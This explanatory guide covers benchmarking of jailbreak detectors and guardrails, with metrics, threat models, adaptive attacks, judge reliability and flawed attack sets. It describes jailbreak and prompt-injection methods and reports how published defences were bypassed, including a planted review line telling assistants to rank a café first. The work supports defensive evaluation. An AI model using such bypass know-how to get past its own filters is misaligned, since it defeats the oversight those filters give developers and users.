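# How to benchmark guardrails and jailbreak detectors against attackers who adapt

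## What a jailbreak detector does and how it is scored

A jailbreak detector, or guardrail, is a filter that works alongside a large language model and labels text as safe or unsafe. If the text is labeled unsafe, the surrounding software can block the exchange and return a stock refusal. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but clever prompts still get round that training. Companies such as Google and Anthropic therefore run filters as a second layer, and Meta publishes some for anyone to download. The makers usually report how many attacks their filter catches, but interpreting that figure requires details it leaves out, starting with the kind of attack tested.

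### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the place of the filter

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. For example, if a museum has told its treasure-hunt chatbot never to reveal where the treasure is, a visitor might ask it for a bedtime story in which a guide whispers the hiding place to a child. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in text the model reads, to make it act against the user's intent. For example, a tourist might ask an assistant to summarise reviews of local cafés, and one review might contain a line telling AI assistants to rank that café first.

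NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between a jailbreak, which the primary user mounts, and an indirect prompt injection, which a third party mounts. But it also uses "direct prompt injection" for some of what users type themselves, and everyday usage is looser still. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained about people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Anyone reading a claim that a detector catches one or the other should check which one its maker tested.

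The two attacks reach the model by different routes, so a detector that scans only the user's message will miss text injected through the café review. Injected text can also be harmless on its face. "Rank this café first" is a fair request from a user but an attack when it appears in a review, so a filter that receives the words without their source has little basis for telling the two apart.

In *SoK*, a survey and test of published guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort detectors by whether they sit in front of the main model, behind it, or inside it. A detector in front reads the prompt and can stop the exchange before the model does any computation. A detector behind reads the answer, where harm may be easier to see than in a prompt written to look innocent, but it has to wait for the model to produce that answer. Wang and colleagues found that the same detector consistently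 added more delay behind the model than in front.

Some systems check both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's earlier system used a separate classifier for each, and attackers got past it by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This took about 50% more compute to run.

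Placement also affects what a test measures. An attack succeeds only if the detector lets it through and the main model then produces the forbidden content, so Wang and colleagues report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that beat the whole system, and the pass rate is the share that get past the detector. On 315 harmful requests in Bengali, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a pass rate of 100%, but the attack success rate was only 4.4% because the main model, Llama 3 8B, refused nearly all of them. The attack success rate was also 4.4% with no detector.

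A filter that reads the model's answers can look more effective than it is, because its score also reflects attacks that the model itself refused. Llama Guard, another Meta filter, let through 70% of attacks on average when it read prompts and only 22.5% when it read answers. But the same attacks succeeded just 23.7% of the time against the undefended model, so most of the difference came from the model's own refusals.

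### Three kinds of detector

The text-reading detectors that need the least computing power are small classifiers fine-tuned (trained further) on examples labelled harmless or malicious. A typical one, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than a modern chatbot has. It takes text and returns a score from 0 to 1; in Meta's example, a plain greeting gets 0.001. Its only labels are "benign" and "malicious", so the output does not distinguish a jailbreak from an injection. It reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one.

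Another approach is to ask a large language model to classify the text. Some teams write instructions for a general-purpose model. Others use models such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, which are fine-tuned for the task and write out a label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemini models as judges of whether a prompt sought help with a cyberattack. Software extracted a yes or no from each judge's reply, so there was no threshold to adjust. The judges could be tuned only by rewording their instructions, and eight alternative wordings brought no significant improvement.

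A tester can often get a graded score from a language model by reading the probability it gave to the word "unsafe". *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) cautions that many guard models are slow and that their raw scores are uncalibrated, meaning that a score of 0.9 need not correspond to a 90% chance of harm. A tester can still apply a threshold to uncalibrated scores, because a threshold relies only on their ranking, but must use data to find the right cut-off.

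A probe does not read the text at all. As the main model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations, and a probe is a small formula that researchers fit to them. The simplest version is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The software flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has only 5,377 parameters. Because the main model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the bill: the best ones that Kramár and colleagues built were about as accurate as the Gemini judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The catch is access. Only someone who can read the model's internals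 can run a probe, so an outside vendor cannot fit one to a closed model.

Working systems mix these. Kramár and colleagues also relied on a probe when its score was very low or very high, and sent the uncertain middle, about 8% of prompts, to a Gemini judge. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Such a system has two thresholds, and any test result holds only for the pair used in the test.

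### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the software blocks everything that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 10 | 65% | 1% | 87% |
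| 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 80% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 10% | 47% |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags 75 prompts, of which 65 are attacks, so its precision is 87%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 25 more attacks but also flags 90 more harmless prompts, so more than half of the flagged prompts are harmless. Precision also depends on the mix, here one attack to ten harmless prompts, and falls as attacks become rarer. Accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, is close to useless on a mix like this one, because a filter that flags nothing is 91% accurate.

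The threshold at which someone runs a detector is its operating point, and it determines both recall and false positive rate. Each row of the table is a different operating point, so the detector has no single "real" recall. A maker who reports 90% recall without the false positive rate may be describing the bottom row.

A false-alarm rate is also imprecise when it is based on only a few false alarms. Two false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts would produce about one false alarm, which is far too few to check the rate.

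Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point on this plot, which makes judges hard to compare. In the cyberattack test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%. But Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.6%. Pro may be the weaker detector or may just flag less readily, and we can't tell which from these figures because neither judge has a threshold to adjust.

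The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the points of the invented table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.93. More than 90% of that area comes from false positive rates above 10%, where hardly anyone would run a filter.

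A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard, which caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The larger version 2 model has an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same rate. Recall at a stated false positive rate is therefore a more useful figure than AUC.

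Even those two numbers describe the detector only on the kind of prompts in the test. Kramár and colleagues had two probes that each flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. They ran both at the same thresholds on prompts containing whole code repositories, where the harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. One probe missed 99% of the attacks because it averaged its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changed the average. The other flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. It relied on the highest scores, and among nearly a million tokens a few harmless ones will probably score high by chance. Splitting a prompt into segments carries a similar risk. If the errors were independent, a classifier that flags 1% of harmless segments would flag nearly 10% of harmless prompts ten segments long.

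### Fixed lists and opponents who adapt

A static attack set is a fixed list of known attack prompts, which the tester picks without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attack is designed for that particular detector or revised in response to it. Several attacks in the tests by Wang and colleagues adapted only to the main model: a search procedure tuned each prompt against that model, and every detector guarding it then received the same prompts. Only three of the nine attack methods generated new inputs for each detector. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set a stricter standard. They object that researchers who run search algorithms against a defence usually take them off the shelf, with little computing power and no adjustment to that defence.

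A fixed sample of misspellings is a good test for a spelling checker because typists do not study the checker and invent errors it will miss. A checker that catches 99% of last year's errors should catch about 99% of next year's. An attacker, however, can choose inputs to get past a jailbreak detector. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a real attacker can do better by learning from each refusal and reusing whatever works. Willison (2025) writes in *Prompt injection* that 99% is a failing grade in application security. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has ample computing power, as is customary in computer security, and they bypassed all 12 of the published defences they tried. A fixed list of well-known attacks is still useful for finding holes in a filter,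 but a good score on it gives a buyer little evidence that the filter will stop an attacker who adapts.

A published detection rate may not show how well a detector protects a system in use, for four reasons. The maker may report recall only on static sets of prompts, and the result may not hold for other prompts. The test prompts may overlap with the data the maker used to train the detector or set its threshold, so a high score may reflect memorization. The report may omit the false positive rate, which readers need to interpret recall because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Finally, it's possible that nobody tried to beat the detector. Adding more or newer prompts to a static set doesn't fix this last problem, because those prompts still weren't written to get past that detector.

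## Deciding which attacker, which system and what counts as a break

The claim that a guardrail "blocks jailbreaks" is too vague to test, because one successful jailbreak refutes it and no number of blocked attempts can confirm it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, advises developers to start by turning usage rules into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, ideally with the expected attackers and any assumptions stated.

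For a detector, the result might read: "If users know how the filter works but see only whether it blocked them, and can make 500 attempts per harmful request, the filter and model X together will give a harmful answer to fewer than 5% of requests." The tester chooses every part of that sentence and should write down those choices before the first run, because a tester who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a combination that looks good.

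### What the attacker can see and do

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a target model, and the same levels apply to a detector. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access.

| What the attacker has | Typical situation | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
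| The detector's internals (white-box) | Anyone can download the detector | Calculate which changes to a prompt lower its score |
| Its scores | The detector's interface returns a number | See whether a change helped, even while the filter still blocks the prompt |
| Its verdicts only | A chatbot either answers or refuses | Learn by trial and error |
| No access (no-box) | The attacker cannot try the detector beforehand | Reuse prompts that worked elsewhere |

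The attacker's access to the main model is a separate choice from access to the detector, though the same model can fill both roles. The detector in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model grade each prompt and uses the probabilities of the possible grades. By default the main model does the grading, so an attacker who has the main model's weights also has the detector's.

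If a product is on sale, a prompt injection attacker can buy it and practise on it. The no-box assumption may therefore fail even when the attacker plants text in a web page and never sees what happens to it.

A benchmark also needs to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Wang and colleagues capped one of their attacks at 200 queries to the main model, while Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 per scenario. An attacker who can download the detector can practise on it without limit. The limit also affects what a success rate means. When people attacked GPT-5 Mini behind Meta's Prompt Guard, about 1% of their submissions succeeded. The automated search eventually broke 75% of its scenarios against the same model and detector. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of scenarios, and the two tests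 used different scenarios.

Account bans can make attempts harder. The AI Security Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone who has access from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, such as bans, which keep that person out. A tester who ignores bans may make an attack look easier than it is, but one who counts them must also say how easily a banned attacker can open another account. Bans do little against prompt injection, because the account that submits the planted text belongs to the victim.

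Providers can also ban testers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges of harm, left out closed models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If a ban cuts a test short, the defence can look stronger than it is because some attacks were never tried, so a tester needs either an exemption from bans or a rule for counting interrupted runs.

Researchers disagree about whether slowing an attacker down counts as protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The AI Security Institute proposes to test safeguards separately and combine the results into an estimate of how much they slow down bad actors. Whether a safeguard can be broken and how much time or effort that takes are different questions, and evaluators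 should state which one their claim concerns.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 treatise on military cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Modern ciphers follow it by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. For a detector, it means assuming that the attacker knows what kind of filter it is, how its makers trained it and where it sits. Carlini and colleagues recommend this assumption as the default. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

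A defender may still keep some things secret. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A random choice that the software makes anew for each prompt meets both conditions. The hidden wording of a judge's instructions is easy to replace, but it fails the second condition if attackers can work it out from the responses. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies partly on a hidden prompt of this kind. Nasr and colleagues broke it in 76% of cases without knowing the design and in 95% with full knowledge. A classifier's weights are a poor secret because replacing them means training a new classifier, which may well share the old one's weak spots.

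*Obfuscated Gradients* is more lenient about weights. It says a threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. By that standard, a company that hosts its own detector and shows users only a refusal can reasonably test against attackers who see only verdicts. It cannot if its interface also gives customers the scores, since an attacker can become a customer. In general, a narrower assumption is legitimate if the restriction exists in use and the claim states it.

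Critics also have to respect the stated assumption. If a maker claims that a defence protects only against attackers who see its verdicts, an attack computed from its weights does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use. The narrowest assumption is that the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues call protection against that attacker a bare minimum, and it is roughly what a static attack set measures.

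### The detector alone, or the detector with its model

The pass rate measures the detector alone, while the attack success rate measures the detector and the main model together. If a tester sends 1,000 attacks, of which 400 pass the detector and 50 produce a harmful answer, the pass rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 5%.

The 40% is the detector's miss rate on these attacks, so its recall is 60%. A buyer who plans to put the detector in front of a different model needs this figure. The 5% is the attack success rate against one combination of detector and model. With the same detector and a weaker model that complied with half of the 400 missed attacks, the success rate would be 20%. Neither figure shows that the detector stops 95% of attacks, because it stopped only 600 of the 950 that failed and the main model dealt with the other 350.

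To find out what the detector contributed, the tester must run the same attacks with it switched off. If 150 succeed, the detector prevented 100 of them, or two-thirds. If only 60 succeed, it prevented 10, and the other 590 attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The pass rate and the attack success rate are the same in both cases. (This assumes that the model responds to each attack in the same way both times. Since answers vary, a real test needs repeated runs.)

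Wang and colleagues found something close to the second case. In their tests, Llama Guard blocked about 30% of attacks when it read prompts, but lowered the average attack success rate by only one percentage point. Detectors that block very different shares of attacks can also end up with almost the same attack success rate. Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of attacks and SelfDefend, which asks a language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, let through 42.5%. The attack success rate was 16.3% with Prompt Guard and 16.0% with SelfDefend.

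A detector can't lower an attack's success rate if the attack already fails against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard static attack against GPT-5 Mini, and it never succeeded, either with no defence or with any of the seven defences they tested. The vendor of any of those defences could have advertised a 0% attack success rate, even though the model achieved the same rate alone. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack succeeded 30% of the time without a defence and 26% with Prompt Guard, so a buyer can learn something from that comparison.

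Even the pass rate is ambiguous for filters that read answers. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested Llama Guard as such a filter, using jailbreak prompts that users had shared online. Both report an attack success rate of 6.1%, but Wang and colleagues give a pass rate of 6.1% and Zhang and colleagues give 96.6%. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues counted every answer the filter let through, including the model's refusals, while Wang and colleagues counted only the harmful answers it missed. A filter should let refusals through, so a high pass rate by Zhang and colleagues' count isn't a fault.

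### Three meanings of "break"

The simplest definition of a break is that the attack text gets past the detector. This is easy to measure and needs no judgement, but it can make a detector look worse than it is, because an attacker may garble a prompt so badly to get it past the detector that the main model can no longer process it correctly.

For a chatbot, a harmful answer is usually a better criterion, but testers set different thresholds for harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had human labellers use a five-point scale too, but counted anything from 3 up as harmful, including partial help with caveats. It also counted instructions that would not work, as long as the model was trying to comply. Counting such instructions suits a test of whether the model obeys its rules, but a test of real-world danger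 should measure whether the answer would help anyone.

For an agent (a model that can send emails or change files), the tester can count completed harmful actions. AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for such tests, gives the agent a user's task and plants an attacker's task in the text the agent reads. Software checks what the agent did. In their main results, Nasr and colleagues counted a break whenever the agent completed the attacker's task. In their public competition, the agent also had to finish the user's task, which is harder to arrange but closer to an attack the victim would not notice. The automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals.

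### Automatic judges need checking

A test can produce thousands of answers, so testers usually have another model judge whether each one is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges, one purpose-built classifier and three small general chat models, with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

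| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

If these answers had come from a test of a guardrail, its attack success rate would have been between 3% and 53%, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions or try a leading commercial model, so a better judge may well exist. But a tester can't know how good a judge is without comparing its verdicts with people's. The measured attack success rate will be too low if the judge misses harmful answers and too high if it labels harmless ones as harmful.

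With a hand-labelled sample, a tester can correct the reported rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the harmful answers that the judge missed. For the HarmBench classifier, 53% × 0.835 / 0.974 gives the correct 45%. Gao recommends only multiplying by precision, and notes that this does not fix low recall. The sample must come from the test in question, because precision falls when harmful answers are rare. It must also include answers that the judge called harmless, because recall can't be estimated without them. Even then, the correction is unreliable for a judge like Qwen2.5-3B, which found only 16 of about 270 harmful answers.

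The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers, which came from the classifier's own validation set. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. People labelled 6,642 answers that another judge had already called harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful, though the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. On a balanced selection of these answers, four judges did little better than chance on average, and the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on plain requests to one model. The judges would probably be more accurate on a whole test, because this selection leaves out the obvious refusals that the first judge had already recognised.

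A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate most when an attack makes many attempts and a single flagged answer counts as success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 500 harmless answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it.

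Taking a vote among judges does not reliably correct their errors, because they tend to fail on the same answers. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. This is especially risky when the detector reads answers and the judge is a similar model, because the judge may miss the same breaks as the detector and leave them uncounted.

Human annotators also make mistakes. In Gao's test, adding an apology to the start of a harmful answer changed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts and twice misled a human annotator. Two people should therefore label each sampled answer independently and settle their disagreements. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

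### When a harmful-content filter passes for an injection filter

A filter for harmful content is working as designed when it lets through an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest invoice to a new address. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard, one such filter, let through 100% of the prompt injections in one test, yet the attack success rate was only 1.33%. A seller could truthfully advertise that fewer than 2% of injections succeeded with the filter in place, even though it blocked none of them. The rate may have been low because the main model ignored the planted instructions, or because the judge looked for harmful content and missed other kinds of success.

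A maker can also get a misleading result by choosing injections that ask for something openly harmful, such as malware. A content filter will catch many of these by their topic, and the maker can then report the result as injection detection. Ordinary instructions make a better test. The tester puts the same sentence once in the user's request and once in a document the assistant reads, and an injection detector should flag it only in the document.

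## Recall on a fixed set of known attacks

The easiest way to test a detector is to run it on a list of known attacks and measure its recall, the share it flags. Anyone who has the list can repeat the test, and the prompts are the same for every detector. But recall depends on what is on the list, and many lists contain attacks that no longer work, near-copies of one another, and prompts that are not attacks at all.

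### Where the attacks come from

Some benchmarks supply harmful requests, and the tester then applies attacks to them. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compiled 100 such requests for *JailbreakBench*, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They wrote 55, took 18 from an older list, AdvBench, and 27 from HarmBench (a framework for comparing attacks) and a related competition. A maker who reports results on all three benchmarks has therefore tested some requests more than once.

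JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics and a collection of complete attack prompts. Some testers use only the plain harmful requests. If a detector flags a plain request for malware, it has recognised a harmful topic, but this is weak evidence that it would recognise the same request inside a jailbreak.

Other sets contain jailbreaks that people have shared online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. The in-the-wild prompts in the tests by Wang and colleagues come from this collection.

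A tester can also produce attacks in bulk. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied ten fixed techniques to 1,879 harmful requests to produce 18,790 jailbreak prompts.

The software company deepset published several hundred short texts, each labelled as a prompt injection or a legitimate request. The texts come without context, so testing whether a detector can distinguish planted instructions from a user's own requires a dataset that includes context, such as AgentDojo.

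### What a fixed set is good for

A fixed set works well as a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail whose developers keep retraining it and track its scores on six public benchmarks through each round of changes. They test new threats on separate sets, drawn mainly from live traffic. It matters little here that the benchmarks are old or that the detector may have trained on them, because a sudden drop in score still reveals a fault.

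A fixed set can also expose large gaps. The table below shows how the first version of Prompt Guard performed in tests by Wang and colleagues, with Llama 3 8B as the main model. The counts and intervals are calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | Prompts | Succeeded with no detector | Flagged by Prompt Guard | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in the wild | 1,000 | 78 | 1,000 | 100% (99.6–100%) |
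| GCG | 100 | 13 | 92 | 92% (85–96%) |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 2 | 58 | 58% (48–67%) |
| TAP | 100 | 13 | 6 | 6% (3–13%) |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 49 | 100 | 100% (96–100%) |
| DrAttack | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6% (3–13%) |
| Requests in Bengali | 315 | 14 | 0 | 0% (0–1%) |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 600 | 136 | 3 | 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 100 | 91 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

Prompt Guard flagged every prompt collected in the wild and almost none of the attacks that unfold over several turns. Nobody had to design an attack against Prompt Guard to find a gap that large. (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming did generate new prompts for each detector, so those three rows don't come from fixed lists.)

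Even high recall on a fixed set is only an upper bound on recall against a determined attacker. As Chao and colleagues point out, attacks made for an undefended model give a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

Recall can fall even if nobody is trying to beat the detector. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection and did not update it afterward. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In their threat model, attackers do not know about the detector, so the miss rate rose because different jailbreaks became popular.

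### A top score that fell from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published sources, including JailbreakBench and the collection by Shen and colleagues, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Its overall score was still 85.3%, because that figure is an average weighted by the number of prompts:

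$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 91.0 + 145 \times 33.8}{1{,}445} = 85.3$$

The new prompts make up a tenth of the test, so they barely affect the overall score. The same model would have scored about 62% on a test with equal numbers of published and new prompts. Neither mix is the correct one, and a reader who sees only the 85.3% can't work out the score for another mix.

These percentages are accuracies, so a guard gets credit for letting harmless prompts through. Harmless prompts make up a much larger share of the published group, which includes 500 ordinary conversations, than of the new group, which has only ten harmless prompts. A guard that flags almost nothing will therefore score much higher on the published group, even if it is equally bad at catching attacks in both.

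Young does not give recall for each group, but the published figures confine it to a narrow range:

| Model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

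LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both groups, so its apparent 26-point loss on the new prompts does not reflect a similar drop in recall. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, by 54 to 62 points.

The recalls above depend on the number of attacks in each group, which the paper's dataset table doesn't report reliably. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The reported accuracies fit the smaller total if Young left out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, and the recalls assume that. The paper also lists 500 in-the-wild prompts in one table and 401 in another.

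Qwen3Guard may have done so much worse on the new prompts because of contamination, meaning that the published prompts were in its training data. But it may also be bad at indirect requests, old or new. More than half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or business, whereas the requests in JailbreakBench are blunt. Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove contamination. Separating the two explanations would take new prompts in the old styles, or one of the tests for overlap with the training data. Across the models, the error rate on the published in-the-wild jailbreaks was 57%, so publication alone did not make prompts easy.

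Some of the new "attacks" also look harmless. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a customer's request for a late refund because of a death in the family. A guard trained to block dangerous content wouldn't be expected to block a refund request. The chemicals question is one of ten "boundary cases", a category in which 88% of the guards' verdicts were scored as letting a harmful prompt through. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement shows only that they applied the same standard. Young withheld the detailed prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from labels like these.

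Recall on new attacks, reported with the false positive rate, is a better basis for choosing a guard than the gap between the two groups, which Young proposes as the main measure. Ranking guards by the gap would reward those that are equally poor on both groups. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it correctly classified only 56.2% of the published prompts.

Two of the guards in the study that write out their verdicts were harder to score because they sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young calls this a new kind of jailbreak, but the danger depends on what the surrounding software does when it finds no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of attacks and explicitly allowed only 12.5%. The rest presumably had no readable verdict.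 If so, its recall would be about 50% in a system that lets such prompts through and about 87% in one that blocks them, though blocking them would also cause more false alarms.

The template of instructions around the prompt can matter just as much. Young tried seven templates on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A recall figure for such a guard is hard to reproduce without the template.

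### Dead attacks, near-copies and bad labels

Many known attacks no longer work on current models. In the table for Prompt Guard, only 78 of the 1,000 in-the-wild prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B with no detector. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT. Success also varies between models. The most popular template on one jailbreak-sharing site worked for 90% of JailbreakBench's requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

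Wrapping a request in a jailbreak can make it less effective. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both plainly and inside jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but the share fell for three of the models. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the automatic judge may have misclassified the answers. In a calibration sample, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. Its error rate must have been lower in the benchmark, where it flagged fewer than 20% of all answers, but the true size of the increase is still uncertain.

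Attacks that no longer work distort recall because they are often easy to detect. Across all the prompts in the Prompt Guard table, recall is 50%. But about 406 attacks succeeded with no detector and about 269 still succeeded with Prompt Guard on, so it prevented only a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Whether a detector should flag a failed attack depends on its purpose. Piet and colleagues let their detector classify unsuccessful jailbreaks either way, while an operator looking for abusive accounts would want to see them. Old attacks can also start working again. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

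The Prompt Guard results also show how one large category can dominate overall recall. In-the-wild prompts make up 40% of the total, and Prompt Guard caught them all. Its recall is 50% across all prompts, but 40% when the nine categories are weighted equally. A maker who tested only in-the-wild prompts could have reported 100%.

A test set full of near-copies covers fewer distinct attacks than its size suggests. The 18,790 prompts that Yang and colleagues produced use ten techniques, and the results depend heavily on the technique. LlamaGuard caught 57% of the prompts overall, but only 3% of those in a common text encoding, 5% of those in a simple cipher and 33% of those in Zulu. It must have averaged about 76% on the other seven techniques. A tester who added another thousand requests in the same encoding would learn almost nothing about how the detector handles an eleventh technique.

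Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of their jailbreak prompts from 76 templates, repeating the popular ones to imitate how often users would choose each. This is a reasonable way to estimate the share of everyday attempts that a detector catches, but it doesn't test the detector on 3,000 different attacks.

Some prompts labeled as jailbreaks are not jailbreaks, and some labeled as harmless are. Piet and colleagues re-examined 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks in the collection by Shen and colleagues, and confirmed 938. They wanted only jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, so some of the prompts they rejected were narrower attacks, such as role-play written for a single purpose. But they also rejected harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. Labeling these as jailbreaks lowers the measured recall of a careful detector and favors one that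 flags everything. Piet and colleagues also found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat, which they used as a source of harmless prompts. If a detector had flagged those, they would have counted as false positives.

### Building the set and reporting the result

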